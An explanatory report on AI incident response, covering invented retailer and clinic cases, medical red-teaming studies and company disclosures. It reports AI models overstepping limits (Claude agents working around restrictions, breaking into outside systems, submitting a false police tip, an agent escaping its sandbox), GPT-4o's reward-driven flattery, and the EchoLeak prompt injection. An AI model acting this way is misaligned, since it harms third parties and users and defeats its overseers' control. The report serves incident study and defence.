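A similar failure can happen without an attacker. Another invented retailer gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. Every hour, about 150 customers ask its chatbot for a refund. Around 100 qualify, and 50 are too late. The chatbot can pay refunds of up to £50 itself, and staff handle larger ones.

At 08:00 on a Tuesday, the provider moves the retailer to a new version of the model. Response times stay normal and no technical errors appear, but the chatbot now promises a refund to 40 per cent of the late customers, or 20 an hour.

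At 11:00, a customer service employee reports that three people have quoted the chatbot's false promises to her. By then the chatbot has made about 60. A manager takes charge, and a colleague opens a shared record and alerts the provider. An engineer reads 50 late requests from that morning and finds 20 false promises, then reads 50 from the day before and finds none. This confirms the failure and suggests something changed overnight or early in the morning.

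At 11:20, the manager rates the incident. No data have leaked and the service is running, so those categories score 1. The financial effect scores 3, because the average promise is worth £80 and the chatbot is giving away about £1,600 an hour. The overall rating is therefore 3 out of 4.

The engineer copies the conversations, the system instructions, the policy documents and the model's version number, which takes ten minutes. At 11:30 she switches off the payment tool. This stops automatic payments, but the chatbot's messages still include promises.

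At 11:45 she adds a filter that replaces any answer about refunds with a fixed statement of the 30-day rule and a link to a human agent. This keeps the total number of false promises to about 75. It would have reached about 120 if the team had waited until 14:00, when it could begin a rollback.

The filter also gives the fixed statement to customers with valid claims. About 75 people an hour now click through to human agents, who can deal with only 40, so the queue grows by 35 an hour and will reach about 80 people by 14:00. The team can accept this for an afternoon but not for a week.

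At 12:30, the engineer tries a new instruction on a private copy of the chatbot: "Never promise a refund after 30 days." She tests it on 200 late requests and 200 valid ones from the past week's logs. False promises fall from 80 to 12, but the chatbot also refuses 20 of the valid requests, including some for faulty goods delivered only days earlier. The manager rejects the change because it would replace false promises with wrongful refusals.

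At 13:30, the provider confirms that the older version of the model is still available. On the same requests, the older version makes 2 false promises and refuses no valid claims. At 14:00, the retailer starts the rollback by moving one refund conversation in ten, or about 15 an hour, to the older version, and an employee reads every answer. By 15:00, half of all refund conversations use the older version, and by 17:00 all of them do. The team then removes the filter but leaves the payment tool off until the next morning.

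The rollback has restored the chatbot, but 75 customers have still been promised money, and 25 of them have already received it. The engineer finds all 75 by searching the saved conversations. After legal advice, the retailer decides to honour every promise, at a cost of about £6,000. The team still does not know why the new version made the promises.

### Finding the cause

Investigators need the logs to establish what happened in each conversation, since a rerun may not reproduce the failure. They can still use repeated runs to measure how often a failure occurs when one condition changes.

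To decide which conditions to test, investigators can use the framework of Ezell and colleagues, which adapts methods from fields such as aviation. They trace an incident through three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how people built the system. They include training data, training methods, the system instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool, or false or outdated information.
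- Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in the system's behaviour. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out an action incorrectly.

Cognitive errors are the factors closest to the incident, and the other two kinds contribute to them. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. An agent's written reasoning can help identify these errors, but it doesn't always accurately reflect how the agent produced its answer.

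Suppose the retailer's engineers find two possible causes in the saved records. The first is a contextual factor, a policy page that still contains an expired holiday offer giving customers 90 days to return goods. The second is a system factor, a line in the system instructions that tells the chatbot to "keep customers happy". The engineers run the 200 late requests with and without each factor.

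| Model version | Expired offer present | "Keep customers happy" present | False promises out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| New | Yes | Yes | 80 |
| New | No | Yes | 14 |
| New | Yes | No | 60 |
| New | No | No | 2 |

The expired offer accounts for most of the false promises. Removing the instruction alone seems to help a little, but the difference between 80 and 60 could be partly chance. The engineers should run each request several times before relying on that difference. The cognitive error is probably one of understanding, because the new version treats an expired offer as current.

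The update and the old policy page both caused the incident, since most of the 75 promises would not have happened if either had been absent. Working out who can fix each cause is more useful than arguing over which one was responsible. The retailer can delete the offer today, but only the provider can investigate why the new version handles dates worse than the old one, and it may never find out.

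Investigators can't get this far without the logs. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Public information shows that its safeguards missed both the malicious email and the harmful output. It doesn't show whether the model misclassified the hidden text as a trusted request, or classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These two errors might need different repairs, and Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need Microsoft's internal records to identify the causes more precisely.

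The retailer deletes the expired offer and rewrites the instruction. Providers eventually retire old models, so the retailer can't stay on the older version and tests the repair on the new one. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend regression testing after any such change, which means rerunning a standing set of cases to check that the repair works and that nothing else has broken. The retailer adds the 400 saved requests to that set. The new version passes, and the retailer upgrades nine days after the incident.

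CoSAI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. If the retailer only blamed the employee who forgot to delete the holiday offer, the same failure could happen the next time someone forgot to delete a page. A better review would recommend giving each offer an automatic end date, requiring the provider to announce updates, and setting up an alert for sudden rises in the share of replies that promise refunds. Each change needs an owner and a deadline. The retailer could also rehearse its response, perhaps with a red team that tries to provoke new false promises.

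### How far anyone has tested the guides

No published account appears to describe an organisation following one of these AI guides through a real generative AI incident and measuring the result. Tuscano and Pagna Disso come closest to a formal trial. They tested the GenAI-IRF framework in simulated incidents and asked AI-security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies to review it. Agreement between raters was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The framework scored 86.4 out of 100 for usability, and incidents took less time to resolve than under the baseline procedures. These results suggest that specialists can understand the framework and apply it consistently, but a simulation can't fully reproduce an incident in which the logs are missing and the provider doesn't answer.

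The other guides are based on less evidence. *Defending AI Systems*, which introduces CoSAI's framework, describes its five case studies as "real-world". One concerns the 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a theft from cloud storage that did not involve a generative model. The other four are about techniques for attacking AI systems, such as planting false entries in an agent's memory. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their proposals with invented scenarios, as does the Japanese institute, which also states that its book "does not present a list of best practices". Ezell and colleagues worked from public information about EchoLeak.

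The general steps have a better record, because security teams have contained, investigated and recovered from computer incidents for decades. The steps specific to AI, such as isolating a single faulty component while the rest of the system keeps running, are less certain to work. Few organisations may be able to test this, since Meghnagi and colleagues say that very few security teams have a documented response for an AI-specific attack.

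## What does a prepared red team add to an incident plan?

Red teams usually work before a release, and by the time they finish they have test questions, scripts for running them, a list of known weaknesses and contacts with experts who can judge the answers. An incident team needs the same things in its first hours. Red-team readiness means keeping these resources, and the people who know how to use them, available after the release.

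### Before release

A night-shift manager can't do much with a list of failures alone, so for each serious finding the red team should also record its severity, what would reveal it in live use, and how staff should respond. The table shows how the methotrexate clinic might do this for three invented findings, with severity from 1 (low) to 4 (critical).

| Finding | Severity | Alarm trigger | Written procedure |
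|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a daily dose of a weekly drug | 4 | Any such draft | Hold the draft for a pharmacist, search past prescriptions and phone affected patients |
| Leaves out a recorded allergy | 3 | 12 or more corrections by doctors in a week | Display allergies from the patient's record beside every draft |
| Cites a guideline that doesn't exist | 2 | A reference that is missing from the clinic's library | Remove references from drafts until the repair |

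The alarm for weekly drugs can go off the first time a draft gives a daily dose, since even one is too many. The allergy alarm needs a threshold. If doctors normally correct five drafts a week for missing allergies, chance alone would produce 12 or more corrections only about once in 180 weeks. The clinic has to measure the normal rate in ordinary use, because red teams deliberately ask hard questions and see far more failures than doctors would.

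In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026), who works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. A red team can test this plan as well as the model. For example, if the clinic plans to use a filter that catches the word "daily", testers can check whether it also catches "each morning".

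### During an incident

When a pharmacist reports that the AI gave the wrong methotrexate dose, the testers first try to reproduce the error. If the AI makes it in 2 per cent of runs, they would need 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A script can do this quickly, while a doctor retyping the question would probably give up and conclude that the report was mistaken. The runs are informative only if the clinic has kept the records needed to recreate the original conditions.

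Next, the testers look for variants of the failure. A pharmacist on the team would know that alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, also comes as a weekly tablet, and check whether the chatbot makes the same mistake with it. The testers should also vary the phrasing. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), from the company John Snow Labs, cites research in which small changes in wording or missing context greatly changed a model's diagnoses and treatment recommendations.

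The testers also need to estimate how widespread the failure is. A text search can find every daily dose of methotrexate, but someone has to read a draft to notice a missing allergy. Suppose a clinician reads a random 600 of the clinic's last 5,000 drafts and finds 12 with an allergy missing. The true rate is then probably between 1 and 3.5 per cent, or 50 to 175 of the 5,000 drafts. The clinic would know to keep searching after contacting the first 12 patients.

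*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at a machine-learning conference in August 2024. For about two hours, 46 participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, asked four models the kind of question a well-meaning clinician might ask. They found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one case, a model had to choose which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant. It assumed a severity score that nobody had given it for the second patient, and used that score to favour the first.

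Two to four months later, the organisers repeated each prompt on each model where participants had seen it fail. The failures recurred in 27 of 37 attempts. Model updates may explain some of the failures that disappeared. Chance probably played a part too, because 4 of the 11 failures in the Llama and Mistral models also disappeared, and the organisers' collaborators hosted those models themselves. An incident team should therefore not close a case just because it can't reproduce the failure in a few tries.

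When Balazadeh and colleagues tried prompts that had caused failures in some models on other models, the failures appeared in 62 of 103 attempts. A hospital that finds a dangerous answer in one product therefore has good reason to test its other products, even those from different providers.

### Checking repairs and later versions

After a repair, testers need to repeat the regression test enough times to catch a rare error. If the methotrexate error still occurred in 2 per cent of drafts, 149 clean runs in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the repair had worked. The testers then add the case and its variants to the permanent test set.

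*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known medical test set of this kind, which came from an event at Stanford University. The 80 participants were clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals, working in teams with at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. They wrote 376 difficult but realistic prompts, such as requests to summarise a patient's notes or suggest a treatment. Two medically trained reviewers judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

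The organisers ran the prompts on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and, in September 2024, on GPT-4o, which was released after the event.

| Version | Inappropriate answers out of 376 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 26% |
| GPT-4.0 | 62 | 16% |
| GPT-4.0 with internet access | 67 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 20% |

Of the 1,504 answers, 20.1 per cent were inappropriate. About half of these contained hallucinations, a third showed bias, and almost a quarter included statements that could harm a patient who followed them. Participants in these tests were trying to provoke errors, so doctors would not necessarily see as many in ordinary use. All the prompts were in English, and today's models are much more capable than the ones in the study.

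The comparison between versions is more useful for incident planning. GPT-3.5 answered 279 prompts appropriately, but 81 of those (29 per cent) got an inappropriate answer from at least one newer version. Chang and colleagues report this as 21.5 per cent because they divide by all 376 prompts. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 failed, 85 got an appropriate answer from at least one newer version. Both counts exaggerate the effect of any single upgrade, because each prompt got three answers from the newer versions and answers vary by chance. Still, a hospital that looked only at the overall failure rate would see an improvement and miss the new errors.

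In July 2026, Pan, Jian and colleagues published a successor study, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, which replaced the human testers with AI agents and examined 15 models. In one test, an agent altered each medical exam question that a model had answered correctly, for up to five rounds or until the model got it wrong. The median model failed on 94 per cent of the questions, and the most robust failed on 69 per cent. In a separate test with 192 cases that were more realistic, the six strongest models all failed more than 70 per cent of the time.

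These rates measure how often a persistent adversary eventually succeeded, not how often the models err in normal use. Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Physicians who checked samples from the exam test judged 96 or 97 per cent valid for two kinds of alteration but only 86 per cent for another. The models date from August 2024 to June 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models now.

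Pan and colleagues also reused 131 prompts based on the Stanford collection, all of which had made earlier GPT models hallucinate. The commercial models hallucinated on 62.6 per cent of them and the open-source models on 72.5 per cent. These figures imply an average of about 67 per cent, although the paper's headline figure is 74 per cent. By either figure, newer models still failed on many old cases, which supports keeping such cases in a permanent test set.

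A permanent test set can become less useful if developers train a model on it, since the model may learn the answers without becoming more reliable. Generating new questions for each test helps, and automation makes it practical to repeat the whole exercise after every update, as Pan and colleagues recommend. But they acknowledge that developers could still tune a model to the kinds of alteration used in their tests. A clinic would benefit from keeping some of its own cases private and regularly writing new ones.

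### What readiness requires

An organisation needs to have five things in place before an incident:

- **People on call.** The plan should name at least two testers, so that one person's holiday doesn't leave the clinic without help.
- **Access to the live version.** Testers need a private copy with the same model version, instructions, documents and tools as the one in use. It must not be able to send test prescriptions to a real pharmacy.
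- **Domain experts.** A clinic needs a doctor or pharmacist who can recognise a wrong answer.
- **Stored findings.** Each record should contain the exact input and output, the model version, the date and the expert's reason for calling the answer wrong.
- **Authority to stop a release.** Someone the testers can reach at any hour must be able to hold back an update or a repair that fails its tests.

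Experts are important to a red team because many medical errors are hard to spot. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate answers tended to be subtle and slow to verify. In one answer, a model stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although her notes listed a caesarean section. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review that includes seven studies of red teaming, describes teams that combined clinicians, computer scientists, bioethicists and other specialists to find a wider range of weaknesses.

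The authority to stop a release is the easiest requirement to overlook. Brennen lists nine topics that an incident policy should address, including who makes decisions during an incident and how staff reproduce and verify failures. The policy should specify who can delay a repair, as well as who can shut the system down. Otherwise, testers may find that a hurried fix makes the chatbot refuse valid prescriptions, but the fix will go live anyway because nobody on duty can delay it.

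A small clinic is unlikely to afford all this alone. It could share a red team with other clinics, or ask its AI provider to include one in the contract. The clinic would still need its own clinician to judge the answers and its own access to the records.

### Rehearsing an invented incident

The Japan AI Safety Institute considers an organisation prepared only if its arrangements work in practice, whatever its formal structure. One inexpensive way to check is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator describes an invented incident to a group of staff and they explain what they would do. The facilitator then adds complications. In the methotrexate case, the provider might not answer its emergency number, or a journalist might call. Red teams can turn their stored findings into realistic scenarios for these exercises. An exercise can reveal that two managers each expect the other to order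 a rollback, but it can't show whether the rollback would work, because nobody touches the live system.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two such exercises with industry. For the first, in June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies met at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. They spent four hours working through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft playbook for such cooperation. It involved AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI.

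The published lessons are fairly general. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, a company blog post, emphasises quick and secure information sharing, regular rehearsals and the security of AI supply chains. This is sensible, but a hospital would have to work out for itself how to respond when a chatbot gives a wrong dose and no attacker is involved.

Brennen describes one of In-Q-Tel's exercises, a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes (convincing fake recordings made with AI) while people are using it to assess a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Participants have to decide what to do about an unreliable tool when people need it most.

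Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends including the engineers and data scientists who understand a model's history in tabletop exercises. In an abstract for the May workshop, published by NIST (2026), he notes that they may never have taken part in an incident response. A clinic should also invite its pharmacist and, if possible, someone from the provider.

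### Does red teaming give false assurance?

Critics argue that a red team finds only what its members think to look for, and that managers then mistake a clean report for proof of safety. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* calls it "performative" to publicly promote red teaming as a comprehensive solution. Balazadeh and colleagues based their workshop on a checklist by Feffer and others, who asked in the title of their 2024 paper whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater".

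The medical studies offer some support for this criticism. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that many specialties were missing from their workshop and that clinicians may use the models for tasks the participants didn't imagine. They also recorded only failures, so nobody could calculate how often the models answered well. Chang and colleagues had no clinical ethicists to review the answers.

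Red teams that concentrate on attackers can also miss unintentional failures. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95 per cent of which were unintentional. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the share may be different now. But a team that tested only whether the chatbot could be tricked into helping a poisoner would miss the methotrexate error.

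As a partial remedy, OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers decide in advance how much they need to cover and then report which categories they left untested. A report for the clinic might state that the testers had not covered children's doses, languages other than English or drugs taken once a week. A manager who read that would have reason to monitor those areas more closely.

Defenders of red teaming can also accept that it will miss some failures and argue that its main value in an incident is speed. The Japan AI Safety Institute assumes that "incidents are inevitable", so an organisation will face failures that its testers did not foresee. A team that already has scripts, access and a pharmacist might identify all the affected drugs within a day of the first report, while an organisation that had to assemble these first might take ten days. If clinics across a country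 produce about three faulty methotrexate drafts a day, as in the earlier example, the prepared team could prevent around 27 of them by finishing nine days sooner.

That saving depends on drafting continuing in the meantime. If the provider switches off prescription drafting as soon as it hears of the error, both organisations prevent the same number of wrong doses, and the faster team only shortens the outage. A fast team also can't help until somebody notices the failure. A clean red-team report could therefore do harm if it persuaded managers to cut back on monitoring, because the testers can't respond to an incident that nobody reports.

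### Whether prepared organisations respond better

The case for readiness rests mostly on reasoning and professional experience. Saul calls planning "the differentiator" between organisations that respond well and those that don't, but his abstract gives no data. CISA's exercises produced lessons and a playbook, but there is no published measure of whether participants handled later incidents better. The medical red-teaming studies measured the quality of models' answers, and none followed a hospital through an incident.

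Large collections of incident reports haven't settled the question either. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident repositories and classified the responses described in 6,893 of them. Their data show what organisations reportedly did, or sometimes only promised to do. They leave it to future research to determine whether the responses worked.

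The simulated trial by Tuscano and Pagna Disso compared procedures and did not isolate the effect of having a red team ready. A more useful study would record how long organisations with and without such a team take to reproduce a real failure and release a tested repair, and how many people the failure affects in the meantime. It would also have to adjust for resources, because organisations able to keep a red team on call probably have more money and staff for the rest of the response.

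## What have AI companies disclosed about their own failures?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published dated accounts of failures in their own systems. The accounts contain facts that outsiders couldn't otherwise get, such as how a faulty version performed in tests before its release. They are also biased, because each company decides which failures to write about and what to leave out.

### OpenAI's over-flattering update

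On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind the product, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports no injuries, though the company acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier and shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

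The fault came from training. In the last stage, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

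A made-up example shows how this can happen even though nobody has told the model to flatter anyone. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10 per cent, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.77 to 0.71. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.71.

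OpenAI's tests before release mostly gave good results. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, "generally looked good", as did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. But those ratings included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI now used as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in the test. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

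OpenAI asks experienced staff to chat with each new version, and some of them warned that this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days, and the new instructions were in place for only the last two.

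OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer early trials to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the sycophantic update because it expected users to notice little difference.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to announce updates, but only its staff know whether a tester's unease has ever stopped a release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare the company's statements with its observed actions, after a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". OpenAI made further changes after some users died.

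### Three faults in the machinery behind Claude

A model's answers can also get worse even though nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults from August and September 2025 in the software and servers that run Claude. The faults overlapped, which made each one harder to find.

| Fault | What went wrong | When | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some ordinary requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August | Corrected the routing from 4 September |
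| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made very unlikely characters probable, so Thai or Chinese could appear in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Rolled back the change |
| Word selection | New code exposed a hidden bug that could discard the most probable next word | From 26 August | Rolled back, on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The last of these had the longest history. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words. In the methotrexate example, a fault that discarded "week" would leave "day" as the only choice. The bug came and went depending on what other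 operations were running and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The routing fault, which sent requests to the wrong kind of server, at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users got many more bad answers than others, because the system tended to send follow-up questions to the same server as the first one. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

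Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check the change, and tries it on a small group. None of these checks caught the faults. One reason Anthropic gives, which applies to agents generally, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may record a success. Anthropic also admits to relying too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

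An evaluation can miss a fault that sends a small share of requests to the wrong servers. Suppose Claude normally gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and 0.8 per cent of the questions, or eight, go to the wrong servers. Even if Claude got all eight wrong, its score would fall only from 90 to about 89.3 per cent, and chance alone can easily move such a score by a full point. An evaluation that doesn't run on the live servers would miss a routing fault altogether.

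Some users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Users were seeing different faults at different rates, and some saw none. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they restrict engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported.

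Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient. It also promised evaluations sensitive enough to tell a working system from a broken one, continuous quality checks on the live service, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. These promises are more specific than OpenAI's, probably because server faults are easier to define than problems with a model's personality.

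### xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, can reply to posts on the social network X. In public posts on 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained the failure in a series of posts on X on 12 July.

According to xAI, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July restored a set of old instructions. These described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directed it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its reply engaging. So if a user wrote something extremist, Grok was likely to give an extremist reply. xAI said that the language model itself was not at fault.

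xAI's staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, as did a great many users. That afternoon, about 16 hours after the update, the company switched off Grok's replies on X. It then found the responsible lines by removing instructions and observing the effect, deleted them, and replayed the threads that had provoked the worst answers. It promised to publish the new instructions and said that it had added monitoring and checks before release. xAI didn't say what tests, if any, the update had gone through beforehand.

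xAI's explanation is partly convincing, because removing one instruction at a time is a sound way to find a cause and the explanation fits what people saw. But xAI didn't publish the results of the experiments behind its conclusion. It had also deliberately added a line to Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and deleted it on 8 July. Outsiders can't tell how much that line contributed.

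Grok had also failed in May 2025, when it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to review such changes more strictly and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later, another change to the instructions went live late in the evening and stayed in place until the following afternoon.

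### Claude's unintended actions during tests

The fourth disclosure is of a different kind, because the failures happened during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, not in a customer's hands. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups them into four types:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
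- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool

The best-known case began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, which it also sells, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a Philadelphia police tip form. Claude filled it in as a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but didn't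 forbid it to submit forms.

That left the model to decide whether a false tip was destructive, which a person would have known at once. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip looks more like the result of a gap in the instructions and very poor judgement. According to PyTorch Korea's summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that vague tasks are common in real use. This is the main reason failures in tests matter to customers, who are unlikely to write better instructions than the company that made the model.

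The tip did no known damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, according to police, the website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. It was still a near miss, and a lucky one, because the police's spam filter stopped it rather than Anthropic's safeguards. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that, in another case, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic judged that, overall, the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

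The police objected to the delay as well as the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Detection accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the delay, so the police would still have heard about the tip ten weeks late if Anthropic had told them the day it found it.

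The logs existed all along, but searching them was difficult. Another of the company's disclosures, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how large such a search can be. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the four. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the false tip. Because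 the search was for break-ins, it could easily have missed a politely worded form.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing Claude's training. Cutting off access is a strong form of containment and easy for the company to verify internally, but it makes the tests less realistic because evaluators can't observe how the model would behave on real websites. The suspension doesn't apply to customers who connect Claude to the web. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that Anthropic does not yet consider its training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, which are central to what it sells.

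Several other disclosures from the second half of 2026 also concern tests. Stan lists Anthropic's own break-ins and an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The companies now describe what their models do to outsiders during development in much more detail than they did in 2025, but these disclosures don't show how often the same models do such things when customers use them.

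### Comparing the four cases

| | OpenAI: GPT-4o | Anthropic: Claude's servers | xAI: Grok | Anthropic: false tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Live product | Live product | Live product | Internal evaluation |
| What failed | Training favoured flattery | Routing and word selection | Old instructions returned | Model invented a witness report |
| Who noticed | Staff, partly from user feedback | Users | Staff and users | Staff, in old logs |
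| How long it lasted | About 5 days | About 6 weeks | About 16 hours | One act, unnoticed for 72 days |
| Containment | New instructions, then rollback | Rollbacks and corrected routing | Replies switched off | Live internet access switched off |
| What missed it | Offline evaluations and A/B test | Benchmarks, spot checks and small trial release | Not stated | Monitoring of the evaluation |
| Main promise | Block releases over bad behaviour | Continuous checks on the live service | More monitoring and checks before release | Better monitoring before access returns |
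| Days from start to full account | 8 | 43 | 5 | 83 |

Good test scores before release misled OpenAI and Anthropic in the first two cases, for different reasons. OpenAI's A/B test measured users' approval, which was close to the fault itself, and counted it as a success, while Anthropic's benchmarks measured the right thing too imprecisely. Running the same tests more often would have helped Anthropic a little and OpenAI hardly at all. Nothing is known about Grok's test scores, and the false tip happened during a test.

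In the same two cases, people gave early warnings. OpenAI heard its testers' concerns and overruled them, while Anthropic couldn't tell for several weeks what its users' complaints meant. Testers and users also complain about versions that turn out to be fine, and neither company has published how often this happens. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about every faulty release and a third of the good ones. Then only a quarter of the releases that worry them are faulty. A sensible company would respond to such a warning by delaying the release and running another test, rather than cancelling it. At xAI the warning was the incident in May, and there is no sign that anybody raised an alarm before the false tip.

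For the three live products, the order of events is consistent with the companies disclosing their failures only because the public had already noticed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the flattery "a big story" and had heard from several journalists about it by 30 April, two days before OpenAI's detailed account. Willison thought the company's first post "relatively thin" and compared the detailed account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Anthropic's users had been complaining for a month when it posted a notice about the faults, which Willison covered on 9 September. That notice, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the full account followed on 17 September. Grok's posts were public as soon as they appeared.

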